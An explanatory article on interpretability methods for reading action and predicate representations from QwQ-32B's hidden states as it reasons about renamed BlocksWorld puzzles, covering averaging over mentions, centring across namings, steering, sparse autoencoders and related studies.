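# Reading concept and action representations from language model activations during chain-of-thought reasoning

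## Hidden states, concept directions and a planning puzzle with renamed words

A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), computes with them, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, try to read the vectors in between. They might look for the vector that represents a relation such as "on top of", or an operation such as picking something up. Reasoning models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of words, and the vector for the same word may change between the start and the end, which makes the search harder and more interesting.

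In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B as it worked on a puzzle about stacking blocks. They argue that the model's vectors for the puzzle's actions gradually lose the everyday meaning of the words that name them and come to represent each action's role in the puzzle. Their measurements might support this claim or only a weaker one. To judge which, the reader needs to know something about the vectors and the puzzle.

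### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. QwQ-32B, for example, splits "attack" into "att" and "ack". Each token is first converted into a vector of several thousand numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A trace of 16,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers produces nearly a million hidden states, so any study examines only a small selection of them.

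Concepts and actions can be read from hidden states because those states carry information from earlier tokens. In the lowest layers, the hidden state for "ack" reflects little beyond the token itself. In higher layers, it can reflect anything in the text so far, including the rules of a puzzle that redefines "attack".

A single number in a hidden state seldom means much. Researchers mostly work from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. On a flat map, for example, east might stand for "someone grasps an object" and north for "past tense", and an arrow pointing north-east would carry both. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that hardly interfere with one another. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness,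 sentiment and the refusal of requests. These findings support the hypothesis as a working assumption, but they don't guarantee that every concept has its own direction.

To compare directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, $u = (3,4)$ has length 5. Its similarity with $(6,8)$, which is longer but points the same way, is 1. Its similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$ with $(4,3)$, 0 with $(4,-3)$, which is at a right angle to it, and −1 with $(-3,-4)$.

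Cosine similarity can be high just because two vectors share a large component. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a similarity of 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposite. Subtracting their average, $(10,0)$, lowers the similarity to −1. A high cosine between two hidden states therefore means little unless we know how much all the hidden states in the comparison have in common.

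Four more tools come up constantly:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A plot of the first two gives a flat map of the set, on which vectors can look close together and still lie far apart in the dimensions that the map leaves out.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "block A is on block B", from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is there to be extracted, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it.
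- Steering changes hidden states while the model runs, by mixing in, adding or subtracting a vector.
- Patching replaces a hidden state outright with another one. Like steering, it bears on use, because one can watch whether the model's answers change.

### BlocksWorld in two vocabularies

BlocksWorld is an old exercise from research on automated planning. A hand moves blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a goal arrangement. The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it from another block. Five predicates (properties or relations that are true or false at a given moment) describe the state: a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing lies on it), the hand is empty, the hand is holding a block, and one block is on another. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up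 a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand is holding the block, and those three conditions are no longer true.

Mystery BlocksWorld, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023 with their benchmark PlanBench, keeps the rules of BlocksWorld but replaces the words for its actions and predicates. A naming is one complete set of these replacements. In naming 1, the original, picking up a block is "attack", putting one down is "succumb", stacking is "overcome" and unstacking is "feast". A block on the table is "planet", a clear block is "province", and an empty hand is "harmony".

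The prompts that Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduce contain the same worked example in both vocabularies. Block C starts on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top.

| Step | Plain wording | Naming 1 | What becomes true, in naming 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from on top of A | feast C from A | pain C, province A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | province C, planet C, harmony |
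| 3 | pick up A | attack A | pain A |
| 4 | stack A on top of C | overcome A from C | A craves C, province A, harmony |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B | pain B |
| 6 | stack B on top of A | overcome B from A | B craves A, province B, harmony |

So "pain" means that the hand is holding a block, and "craves" means that one block is on another. The same paper's appendix lists these two the other way round, evidently because two column headings were swapped. The rules in the prompt show that the appendix is wrong, since "craves" links two blocks and "pain" applies to one. Likewise, "on" takes two blocks and "holding" takes one in the BlocksWorld definition reproduced in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026).

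### What the renaming separates

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced growing shares of the action and predicate names in 40 BlocksWorld instances with meaningless tokens. Renaming makes no difference to a planning program, because the puzzle keeps the same states, legal moves and shortest plans, so any loss of accuracy must come from the vocabulary. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, solved 67.5% of the instances with no renaming, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. With 40 instances, the results at intermediate levels of renaming are noisy, but the overall fall is large. The model always attempted a plan, and the additional failures were malformed or illegal moves.

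Renaming also solves a problem with reading hidden states. Suppose a researcher finds that the hidden states for "pick up" in the plain puzzle form a tidy group. The group could reflect the action's role in the puzzle. It could equally reflect what "pick up" means in ordinary English, where picking up typically leads to holding, as Obadinma and Zhu (2026) note in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. The researcher can't tell which from the plain puzzle, because the word and the role always occur together.

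Kharlapenko and colleagues used fifteen namings, the original and fourteen of their own, which makes it possible to separate a word's dictionary meaning from the action it stands for in the puzzle. Picking up is called "attack" in the first naming, "illuminate" in the second and "swim" in the fourth. If the hidden states for these three words become more similar as the model works, their dictionary meanings are a poor explanation. The same word can also stand for different actions in different namings. For example, "harvest" means picking up in naming 8 and putting down in naming 10.

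Renaming the words still leaves clues other than their roles. The prompt keeps its sentence patterns, so "attack" and "illuminate" each take one block, while "feast" and its counterparts take two, joined by "from". Words that appear in the same patterns, next to the same neighbours, could have similar hidden states for that reason alone.

### QwQ-32B on the renamed puzzle

QwQ-32B dates from March 2025 and is old by the standards of late 2026. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose it because it did well on both versions of the puzzle among the open models they tried. It solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles in plain wording, with traces averaging about 3,600 tokens. It solved 35% of the same puzzles in naming 1 (33% elsewhere in the paper), with traces averaging about 16,200 tokens. Runs were limited to 24,576 tokens, so some of the failures may be traces that were cut off.

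A score of 35% is good compared with other models' scores. GPT-4.1, instructed to think step by step, fell from 92% to 18%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model the same size as QwQ-32B, fell from 38% to 0%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model also that size, fell from 81% to 8%.

Naming 1 is also one of the easier vocabularies. QwQ-32B's accuracy averages about 25% over the fourteen namings other than naming 3, but it varies widely among them. The table shows a selection of namings, including some of the five (16 to 20) that Kharlapenko and colleagues added to find out what makes a vocabulary hard.

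| Naming | Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 0.65 |
| 13 | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 0.48 |
| 2 | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 0.47 |
| 1 | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 0.33 |
| 20 | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| 17 | chop, serve, season, taste | 0.27 |
| 11 | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 0.14 |
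| 18 | release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
| 10 | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |
| 16 | open, close, connect, disconnect | 0.05 |

Their explanation is that words that belong together interfere most. Gardening and legal proceedings each suggest a coherent but false setting with its own rules, which the model has trouble disregarding. An incoherent mixture suggests no such setting, so it interferes less. The bottom of the table fits this explanation well, but the middle fits less well. Cooking is as coherent a domain as gardening yet scores slightly above average, and pure nonsense words, which should interfere least, reach only 0.29.

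Some of the difficulty may come from words whose ordinary meaning conflicts with the action they name. In naming 18, "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down, and in naming 10, "plant" means lift a block. But naming 16 uses the almost apt "connect" for stacking, and its results are no better than those for the gardening words. Ordinary word meanings clearly interfere here, and coherence is a reasonable first guess at the cause.

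QwQ-32B solved 65% of the puzzles in naming 3, which uses random strings, with traces of only about 2,000 tokens. The traces show that it did this by recognizing the task as BlocksWorld, matching each string to a familiar action and solving the familiar puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that its training data contained some version of Mystery BlocksWorld. They left naming 3 out of their analysis of hidden states because a model that translates the strings at the start doesn't need to work out their meanings as it reasons.

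### Newer models and renamed puzzles

Since QwQ-32B, the drop in performance caused by renaming has become much smaller, at least for the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tested models on 360 tasks from eight planning domains, first with the original names and then with every action, predicate and object name replaced by a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 245 solved tasks to 231, close to the 234 of the best conventional planner in the comparison. GPT-5 went from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. These tasks are also far harder than QwQ-32B's four-block puzzles, with up to 477 blocks in BlocksWorld. On the 45 BlocksWorld tasks, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 19 solved to 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34 to 31. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning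 Problems* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which performed well on a version of BlocksWorld disguised as a graph problem, though somewhat worse than on the plain version.

Misleading words still seem to hurt performance more than gibberish does. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planner that wraps a language model in a loop of search and automatic checking. With Qwen3-32B, the planner solved 74.0% of BlocksWorld instances with misleading words and 78.7% with gibberish. With gpt-oss-120b, it solved 76.7% and 100%, and with Gemma 4 31B, it solved every instance in both conditions. Because the loop corrects many of a model's mistakes, the comparison between vocabularies is more informative here than the absolute scores.

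Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to invent names, rewarding it whenever a stronger model failed to plan with them. Without any planning aids, DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 89% of BlocksWorld tasks in plain wording, 56% with random English words and 33% with the small model's invented names. On the same three versions, o4-mini solved 92%, 44% and 40%. Both models are from 2025, so the newest ones may lose less accuracy when names change.

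Obadinma and Zhu's follow-up is more relevant to reading hidden states. When they asked the models what the strange words stood for, the models recovered most of the meanings, and they planned well once they had the translated puzzle. A model can evidently work out a word's role and still plan badly when the puzzle uses that word. Results in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) suggest something similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 66.3% of Mystery BlocksWorld tasks by itself and 96.7% when it wrote the rules as a program for a logic solver. Finding the role of "attack" encoded in a hidden state would therefore leave open whether the model uses it to plan.

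Recognition, the problem with naming 3, has become more common. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified BlocksWorld and three other domains from their structure, even with every name scrambled. This seems to have helped it little, since renaming led it to solve seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it recognised and seven fewer across the four it didn't. Recognition is still a problem for work on hidden states, because a model that recognises BlocksWorld can reuse the vectors it already has for picking up and stacking. A resemblance between namings would then come from prior knowledge. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw no sign of recognition in QwQ-32B's traces outside naming 3, which is somewhat reassuring, but the traces may leave out information that the hidden states contain.

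## Extracting a vector for an action or relation

QwQ-32B writes "attack" many times while working on naming 1, and the hidden states differ from one mention to the next. To compare "attack" with "illuminate", Kharlapenko and colleagues needed a single vector for each word at each stage of the reasoning, so they averaged the hidden states over mentions. They took this method from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used it in a much simpler setting.

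Park and colleagues arranged common words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words produced by moving at random between neighbours on the grid. At each point in the list, they averaged each word's hidden states at one layer over the last 50 tokens. Once the list was long enough, a PCA plot of the averages looked like the grid.

In that task, every token is one of the words under study, so with sixteen words, a 50-token window contains each word about three times. Every word is a single token and always marks the current position of the walk. In a reasoning trace, by contrast, names of actions are sparse, often span several tokens, and appear in plans, doubts and corrections.

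### From mentions to a vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a timestamp and, in each trace of a batch, take the window of tokens that ends there.
2. Find every token sequence in the window that spells the name of the action or predicate, such as "att" followed by "ack". Add the one token that comes before it.
3. At a chosen layer, average the hidden states within each mention.
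4. Average the results over all mentions in all traces of the batch.

As a formula:

$$\mathbf{r}_a^{N,L,T} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s}\mathbf{h}_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the action or predicate, $N$ the naming, $L$ the layer and $T$ the timestamp. $S$ is the set of all mentions in the batch, $s$ is the set of token positions in one mention, and $\mathbf{h}_i^L$ is the hidden state at position $i$. The result is the in-naming vector.

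Suppose that hidden states have only two dimensions and that a batch of two traces contains three mentions of "attack":

| Trace | Token before | "att" | "ack" | Average of the mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (6, 3) | (3, 2) |
| A | (1, 0) | (4, 5) | (10, 7) | (5, 4) |
| B | (2, 6) | (0, 9) | (1, 12) | (1, 9) |

The in-naming vector is the average of the last column, (3, 5). Each mention counts equally, so trace A, which has two mentions, has twice the influence of trace B. A trace in which the model repeatedly proposes and withdraws the same move can therefore dominate a batch. If each trace counted equally instead, the result would be (2.5, 6), the average of (4, 3) for trace A and (1, 9) for trace B.

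Averaging within each mention first prevents spellings that the model splits into more tokens from getting more weight.

Including the token before the name is odder, and Kharlapenko and colleagues don't explain it. A plausible reason is that a language model predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous one. In the upper layers, the hidden state just before "att" should therefore reflect the model's choice of action. The in-naming vector then combines the state of preparing to write a word with the state of having written it.

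The proportions of this mixture depend on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the name. The preceding token contributes half of the mixture for a mention if the name is one token long, a third if it is two tokens long, and a fifth if it is four. At "att", the model has not yet processed the rest of the word, so only the hidden state at "ack" can reflect the complete name. Since names in different namings split differently, some of the distance between their vectors may come from the tokenizer.

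### Batches, windows and noise

Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the procedure at every layer and every 200 tokens. This gives 50 timestamps up to token 10,000, so the four actions and five predicates, each in fourteen namings, yield 6,300 vectors per layer. In their comparisons, they use the timestamps at 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens as reference points.

The window is 100 tokens in the paper's main text but 200 in its appendix. Readings are 200 tokens apart, so the longer window covers the whole trace, while the shorter one skips every other stretch of 100 tokens. According to the appendix, 200 tokens were enough for a batch to contain at least ten mentions of an action. A batch of 40 traces would then have as few as ten mentions in 8,000 tokens, so some of the vectors may be based on very little text.

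QwQ-32B solves roughly 20% of renamed puzzles, so 200 puzzles yield about 40 correct traces. Kharlapenko and colleagues computed the steering vectors from these correct traces, but used the full set of puzzles for general analysis. A vector in a similarity plot may therefore include failed attempts in its average, while a vector used for steering does not.

The 20% is also only an average. Accuracy was 5% for naming 10, which uses gardening words, so 200 puzzles would yield about ten correct traces. Unless the batches included failures, vectors for the hardest vocabularies must be based on fewer traces than the others. Late windows also have fewer traces, because a trace that ends after 6,000 tokens contributes nothing to a window at 7,000.

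Small numbers matter because noise lowers cosine similarity. Imagine that the hidden state at each mention is the sum of a fixed vector of length 1, which represents the action, and random noise of length 3. Averaging over $n$ mentions shrinks the noise to a length of $3/\sqrt{n}$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so two such averages for the same action have a cosine similarity of about

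$$\frac{1}{1 + 9/n}$$

The similarity is 0.53 with ten mentions each and 0.82 with 40, although the model represents the action in exactly the same way in both cases. Real mentions are less independent, since those in the same trace share a puzzle and often a sentence pattern, so extra mentions raise the similarity less than the formula implies. Still, if a model names actions more often once it starts to build plans, the measured similarity between namings will rise for that reason alone. Reporting the number of mentions behind each vector, or sampling the same number at every timestamp, would show how much this matters.

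In their simpler task, Park and colleagues recovered a grid that was wider in the middle than at the edges. They attribute this to the random walk, which visits the central words more often, and conclude that the averages reflect both the structure of the grid and the frequency of the words.

### Finding the mentions

Searching for token sequences is an imperfect way to find mentions of an action because it matches only spelling. Tokenizers often use different tokens for the same word when it is capitalized or follows a space, so a search has to cover several variants. They may also split inflected forms such as "attacking" at a different place, causing the search to miss them.

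The opposite error, counting a word as an action when it has its ordinary meaning, is probably worse. In naming 14, "question" means pick up and "resolve" means put down, and in naming 9, "construct" means pick up. A model reasoning about a puzzle could easily write that the question asks for a plan, that it must resolve a conflict, or that it will construct a sequence of moves. The search would count all of these as mentions of actions, and the procedure has no step to filter them out. The problem affects some namings much more than others, because words like "attack" and "feast" seldom occur in reasoning about blocks except as names of actions.

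Kharlapenko and colleagues left predicates out of their comparison between plain and renamed traces because, they say, the predicate tokens in the plain puzzle are much harder to identify. "On" occurs in "on the table" and "on top of", which stand for different predicates, and also in "based on" and "move on". "Clear" can describe a block or a conclusion. Renaming makes the predicates easier to find, because "craves" rarely has another meaning in a trace about blocks. But the comparison covers only the four actions, and without plain vectors for the predicates, nobody can check whether the vector for "craves" comes to resemble the one for "on top of".

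### What the average leaves out

Averaging the activations across mentions of an action keeps what the mentions have in common and cancels much of the rest. The aim is a vector for picking up in general, whichever block the hand picks up. The average also keeps common features unrelated to the concept, such as a shared sentence pattern, so Kharlapenko and colleagues then subtract the average over all actions.

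The most obvious information lost is which blocks are involved. Mentions of "craves" in the goal of the worked example include "Block A craves Block C" and "Block B craves Block A". Whatever the hidden states hold about A, B and C largely cancels out over a batch of different puzzles, so a vector for "on" carries almost no information about which block is on which. Individual hidden states may also lack the second block, because the model has processed only the first block's name when it reaches "craves". They can include the second block only if the model retrieves it from earlier text or predicts it.

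The vector also doesn't capture the status of a statement. A trace might contain "attack A", "if I attack A, then pain A" and "I can't attack A because province A is false". The model proposes an action in the first, explores its consequences in the second and rejects it in the third, but all three count equally toward the vector. Likewise, "A craves C" may describe the current state, the goal, or a situation that the model has just ruled out. Recovering these distinctions requires a more fine-grained method, usually a probe.

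Mixing these cases could also make the representation seem to change. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 2 when the model adopts an action and −2 when it rejects one. If three quarters of the mentions in an early window are rejections, the average is −1. If the proportions are reversed in a later window, the average is 1. The average changes even though the model represents adopted and rejected actions exactly as before.

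A shift like this is plausible in the puzzle traces. Kharlapenko and colleagues read traces from QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model and found that the first half mostly consists of comparing states, working backwards from the goal and trying out actions. The models then build plans and check them. Sorting mentions by status before averaging would test whether the mixture matters, but a person or model would have to label each mention, and the counts in each window would be even smaller.

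### Asking the model about the word

A researcher can also get a vector for a word without a reasoning trace. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studied whether Anthropic's Claude models detect when a concept's vector has been added to their hidden states. To get vectors for 50 words, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the mean hidden state for other words.

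The recipe uses a fixed sentence and a fixed token position, so researchers don't have to find mentions of the concept or choose a window of tokens around them. Lindsey preferred it to using texts that suggest a concept, because different models may represent different concepts at different tokens of the same text. The vectors evidently carry the intended meaning. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model's response denied noticing anything unusual and added that the ocean remained calm.

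For broader ideas, Lindsey used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Subtracting the hidden state for an ordinary prompt from the one for the same prompt in capital letters gives a vector for "all caps", which the model associated with shouting. A similar pair, such as two descriptions of a puzzle that differ only in whether A craves C, could isolate a predicate. The resulting vector would be specific to those two blocks, unlike an average over mentions.

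For "attack", the prompt would presumably yield a vector for the everyday meaning of violence or criticism. This vector is useful to compare with the in-naming vector because Kharlapenko and colleagues claim that the everyday meaning fades during reasoning. If they are right, the two vectors should become less similar as the trace goes on. A low similarity at a single timestamp would be weak evidence, however, because the vectors come from different positions in different kinds of text. One could also put the rules of naming 1 before the prompt. The vector would then reflect how the model interprets the rules just after reading them, and comparing it with vectors from late in a trace would give some idea of what the reasoning adds.

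Prompt-based vectors carry more than the meaning of a word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied Lindsey's recipe to 500 concepts in the open model Gemma3-27B and found that a single direction accounts for 18.4% of the variance among the vectors. One end of this direction promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other end promotes words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". The direction seems to reflect how definite a concept is for the model. Subtracting the mean over other words doesn't remove this component, because concepts differ in how much of it they have. Invented names such as "flixate" might well lie together at the ambiguous end, which would make their vectors look alike for reasons unrelated to blocks.

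### Vectors for reasoning as a whole

Other researchers average over far more than the mentions of a word, and get vectors for something broader than an action. In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) looked for vectors representing deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). They wrote two prompts for each problem, a strong one that supports correct reasoning and a weak one that tends to cause failure, and kept the problems the model solved only with the strong prompt. For each run, they averaged the hidden states over every token the model generated. They then trained a linear probe to tell successful runs from failed ones, and used its weights, one per dimension, as the vector.

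Adding the vector for deduction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deductive problems from 49.0% to 55.2%, so the vector contains something useful, but it is less clear what. Every successful run in the training data came from a strong prompt and every failed run from a weak one, so the probe could succeed by detecting the prompt or the writing style it produces. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each of the three vectors raised accuracy from 76.3% to about 78%, even though they are nearly at right angles to each other. They may all help with reasoning in general, in different ways, rather than with the specific types of reasoning they are named after.

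Applied to the blocks puzzle, the same method would yield a direction for solving it well. The method could not isolate the action of picking up a block, because "attack", the puzzle's word for that action, makes up a small share of the tokens in a trace and occurs in both successful and failed traces.

In *CoT Vectors*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a model twice on each question and its correct answer, including the chain of thought (the worked reasoning between the two) in only one run. The vector is the difference between the two runs' hidden states at the answer tokens, averaged over those tokens and then over examples. Each example therefore counts equally, however long its answer, unlike the traces in Kharlapenko and colleagues' batches.

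The idea comes from the arithmetic of attention, the operation by which a language model gathers information from earlier tokens. Attention takes a weighted average over those tokens, so adding a chain of thought shifts its output in a simple way:

$$\text{output with chain} = \text{output without} + \mu\,(\text{output from chain alone} - \text{output without})$$

The number $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the chain. If the output is (4, 0) without the chain and (0, 8) from the chain alone, and a quarter of the attention goes to the chain, the output becomes (3, 2). The formula is exact for a single attention head, but each layer runs many heads in parallel. The measured vector combines the effects of many heads and layers, so the formula explains why a shift should exist but does not predict what it looks like.

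The shift also depends on the content of each chain, and averaging over examples again keeps only the common part. Wu and colleagues' vectors improved accuracy by an average of 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other, but they were unreliable, and their effect varied so much by layer that the average over all layers fell below the unmodified model. Vectors from the middle layers did worst, and Wu and colleagues found that hidden states in those layers vary most between examples. The tasks were mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so the middle layers may not do as badly on the actions of a small puzzle.

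A small change could make their comparison better suited to the puzzle. One could take a correct plan in naming 1, present it once after the reasoning trace and once directly after the puzzle, and compare the hidden states only at the tokens that spell "attack". Since the word, its everyday meaning and its place in the plan would be the same in both runs, the difference would show what the trace contributes to the model's representation of the word.

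### Features found without a word list

Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance which concepts to look for. It is a separate, smaller network that learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out afterwards what it stands for by looking at the texts in which it is active. In a renamed puzzle, they could check which features are active at "attack", and whether a feature for lifting or grasping also becomes active as the reasoning proceeds. But because the dictionary is learned from other text, a role that exists only in this puzzle may have no feature of its own and appear as a combination of several others.

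Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether models rely on the same features when they answer directly as when they reason first. They read the hidden state only at the answer, arguing that averaging over the whole chain of thought would be noisy and that the answer position already encodes the relevant concepts. This suits their question, but it would hide any change during the chain of thought.

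Removing the features that both runs shared lowered the probability of the answer considerably, while removing other active features barely changed it. However, the degree of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the same is true of the puzzle, finding a "lifting" feature at "attack" would be only weak evidence that the model uses it.

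Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's whole vocabulary instead. Their Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, namely the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. To compute it, they measure how a small change in a hidden state alters the final layer's hidden states at the same and all later positions. They average these effects over a thousand ordinary texts:

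$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ translates a hidden state at layer $\ell$ into the format of the final layer, where the model's output weights turn it into a score for every token. This gives a ranked list of words for any single hidden state. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly".

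The lens works on one hidden state at a time, so it keeps most of the information that averaging over mentions discards. It could reveal "lift" or "grab" when applied at "attack", and perhaps "impossible" when applied to a rejected move. It might also show that a model is translating the puzzle into ordinary BlocksWorld without writing the translation out.

The lens is limited to directions for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in text the model reads) appears as two separate entries. An abstract role without a common name might not appear at all. The lens's output is also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

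Gurnee and colleagues also approximated each vector from the "Tell me about" prompt by a combination of 16 lens directions, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. This small part had more effect than the rest when the model had to name something. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace it with another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the lens part of the concept vectors, and in 5% when they used the rest at equal strength. If in-naming vectors have a similar makeup, a cosine between two of them mostly compares components that have little to do with the words the model could give for the action. Those components may still matter for planning, which the experiment didn't test.

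Relations are also hard to read with the lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe its output as a bag of concepts, since a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. A list with "on", "A" and "C" at the word "craves" would fit "A on C" and "C on A" equally well.

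## Separating the concept from the word

The in-naming vector for "attack" mixes the action of picking up a block with everything else that mentions of "attack" have in common, including what the word means in ordinary English. To isolate the action, Kharlapenko and colleagues first subtract an average over the actions of one naming and then average the results over many namings. They don't write the vector as a sum of parts, but their procedure makes sense only if it is roughly one:

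$$\mathbf{r}_a^{N} = \mathbf{m}^{N} + \mathbf{w}_a^{N} + \mathbf{c}_a + \mathbf{e}_a^{N}$$

Here $\mathbf{m}^{N}$ is what all actions in naming $N$ share, such as being an instruction in a text about blocks. $\mathbf{w}_a^{N}$ is the ordinary meaning of the word that names action $a$, $\mathbf{c}_a$ is the action's role in the puzzle, and $\mathbf{e}_a^{N}$ is noise. The layer and the timestamp stay fixed. Only $\mathbf{c}_a$ depends on the action but not on the naming, which makes it possible to separate it from the other terms.

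### What centring and averaging remove

Centring subtracts the average over the set $A$ of all four actions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a^{N} = \mathbf{r}_a^{N} - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A}\mathbf{r}_{a'}^{N}$$

This removes $\mathbf{m}^{N}$ completely, since it is the same for every action. The five predicates have their own average. The cross-naming vector is then the average of the centred vectors over the set $\mathcal{N}$ of namings, of which there are 14 without naming 3:

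$$\bar{\mathbf{r}}_a = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{N \in \mathcal{N}}\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a^{N}$$

An invented example has two actions, two ways of naming them, and three coordinates. The first coordinate holds what the actions share, the second the role, and the third the word's ordinary meaning.

| Word | Action | Raw vector | Centred vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | pick up | (10, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 2) |
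| succumb | put down | (10, 0, −1) | (0, −1, −2) |
| illuminate | pick up | (6, 2, −2) | (0, 1, −2) |
| silence | put down | (6, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 2) |

Before centring, "attack" is closer to "succumb" (cosine 0.91) than to "illuminate" (0.82), although "attack" and "illuminate" stand for the same action. Centring alone lowers the cosine between "attack" and "illuminate" to −0.6, because the words' ordinary meanings now dominate. Only averaging over the two namings recovers the roles, which are (0, 1, 0) for picking up and (0, −1, 0) for putting down.

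The ordinary meanings cancel exactly in this example because the numbers were chosen that way, but those of real words cancel only approximately. If the word parts in 14 namings are independent and equally long, their average is $1/\sqrt{14}$, or about 27%, as long as a single one. Averaging reduces noise in the same way.

Centring also removes whatever the roles have in common, for example that every action moves one block. The cross-naming vector for picking up therefore represents how picking up differs from the other three actions. It may also contain more than the role, because averaging preserves anything tied to an action in every naming, including the sentence patterns that stay the same in every prompt.

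The procedure also assumes that the role is the same in every naming. It weights every naming equally in the average, so naming 10, in which QwQ-32B almost always failed, counts as much as naming 13, one of its best. If the model never works out what "plant" stands for, the vector for "plant" dilutes the average.

### Whether meanings add up at all

A word's role and its ordinary meaning might also be entangled, so that the vector can't be described as a sum of separate parts. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption about translation, asking whether the hidden state for a word such as "book" consists of a concept plus a language, or whether each language has its own version of the concept that can't be separated from that language.

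In one experiment, researchers averaged the hidden states for the same concept from translation prompts in five input languages. They then patched the average into a prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to translate a different word from French to Chinese. If the model represents concept and language separately, the average should keep the concept and blur only the language, but if the two are entangled, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. The model produced the Chinese word for the patched-in concept, with higher probability than when the hidden states came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages didn't raise the probability in this way, so the gain seems to come from mixing languages. Other models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 1.5 7B, showed the same improvement.

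This is encouraging for cross-naming vectors, but the model learned in training that "book" and its German translation mean the same thing, whereas "attack" and "illuminate" have nothing in common until it works out the rules of the puzzle. Dumas and colleagues also used only simple concepts and warn that complex ones may behave differently. An advantage of their test is that the model must use the average to answer. Steering with cross-naming vectors is the nearest equivalent for the puzzle.

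### How independent the words are

Ordinary meanings probably make up a substantial part of the vectors. *Code over Words* (2026) tested language models on Baba Is You, a game whose rules are text that the player can change. The models had trouble suppressing what they had learned about words when the current rules contradicted it, for example when lava, normally dangerous, was safe. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

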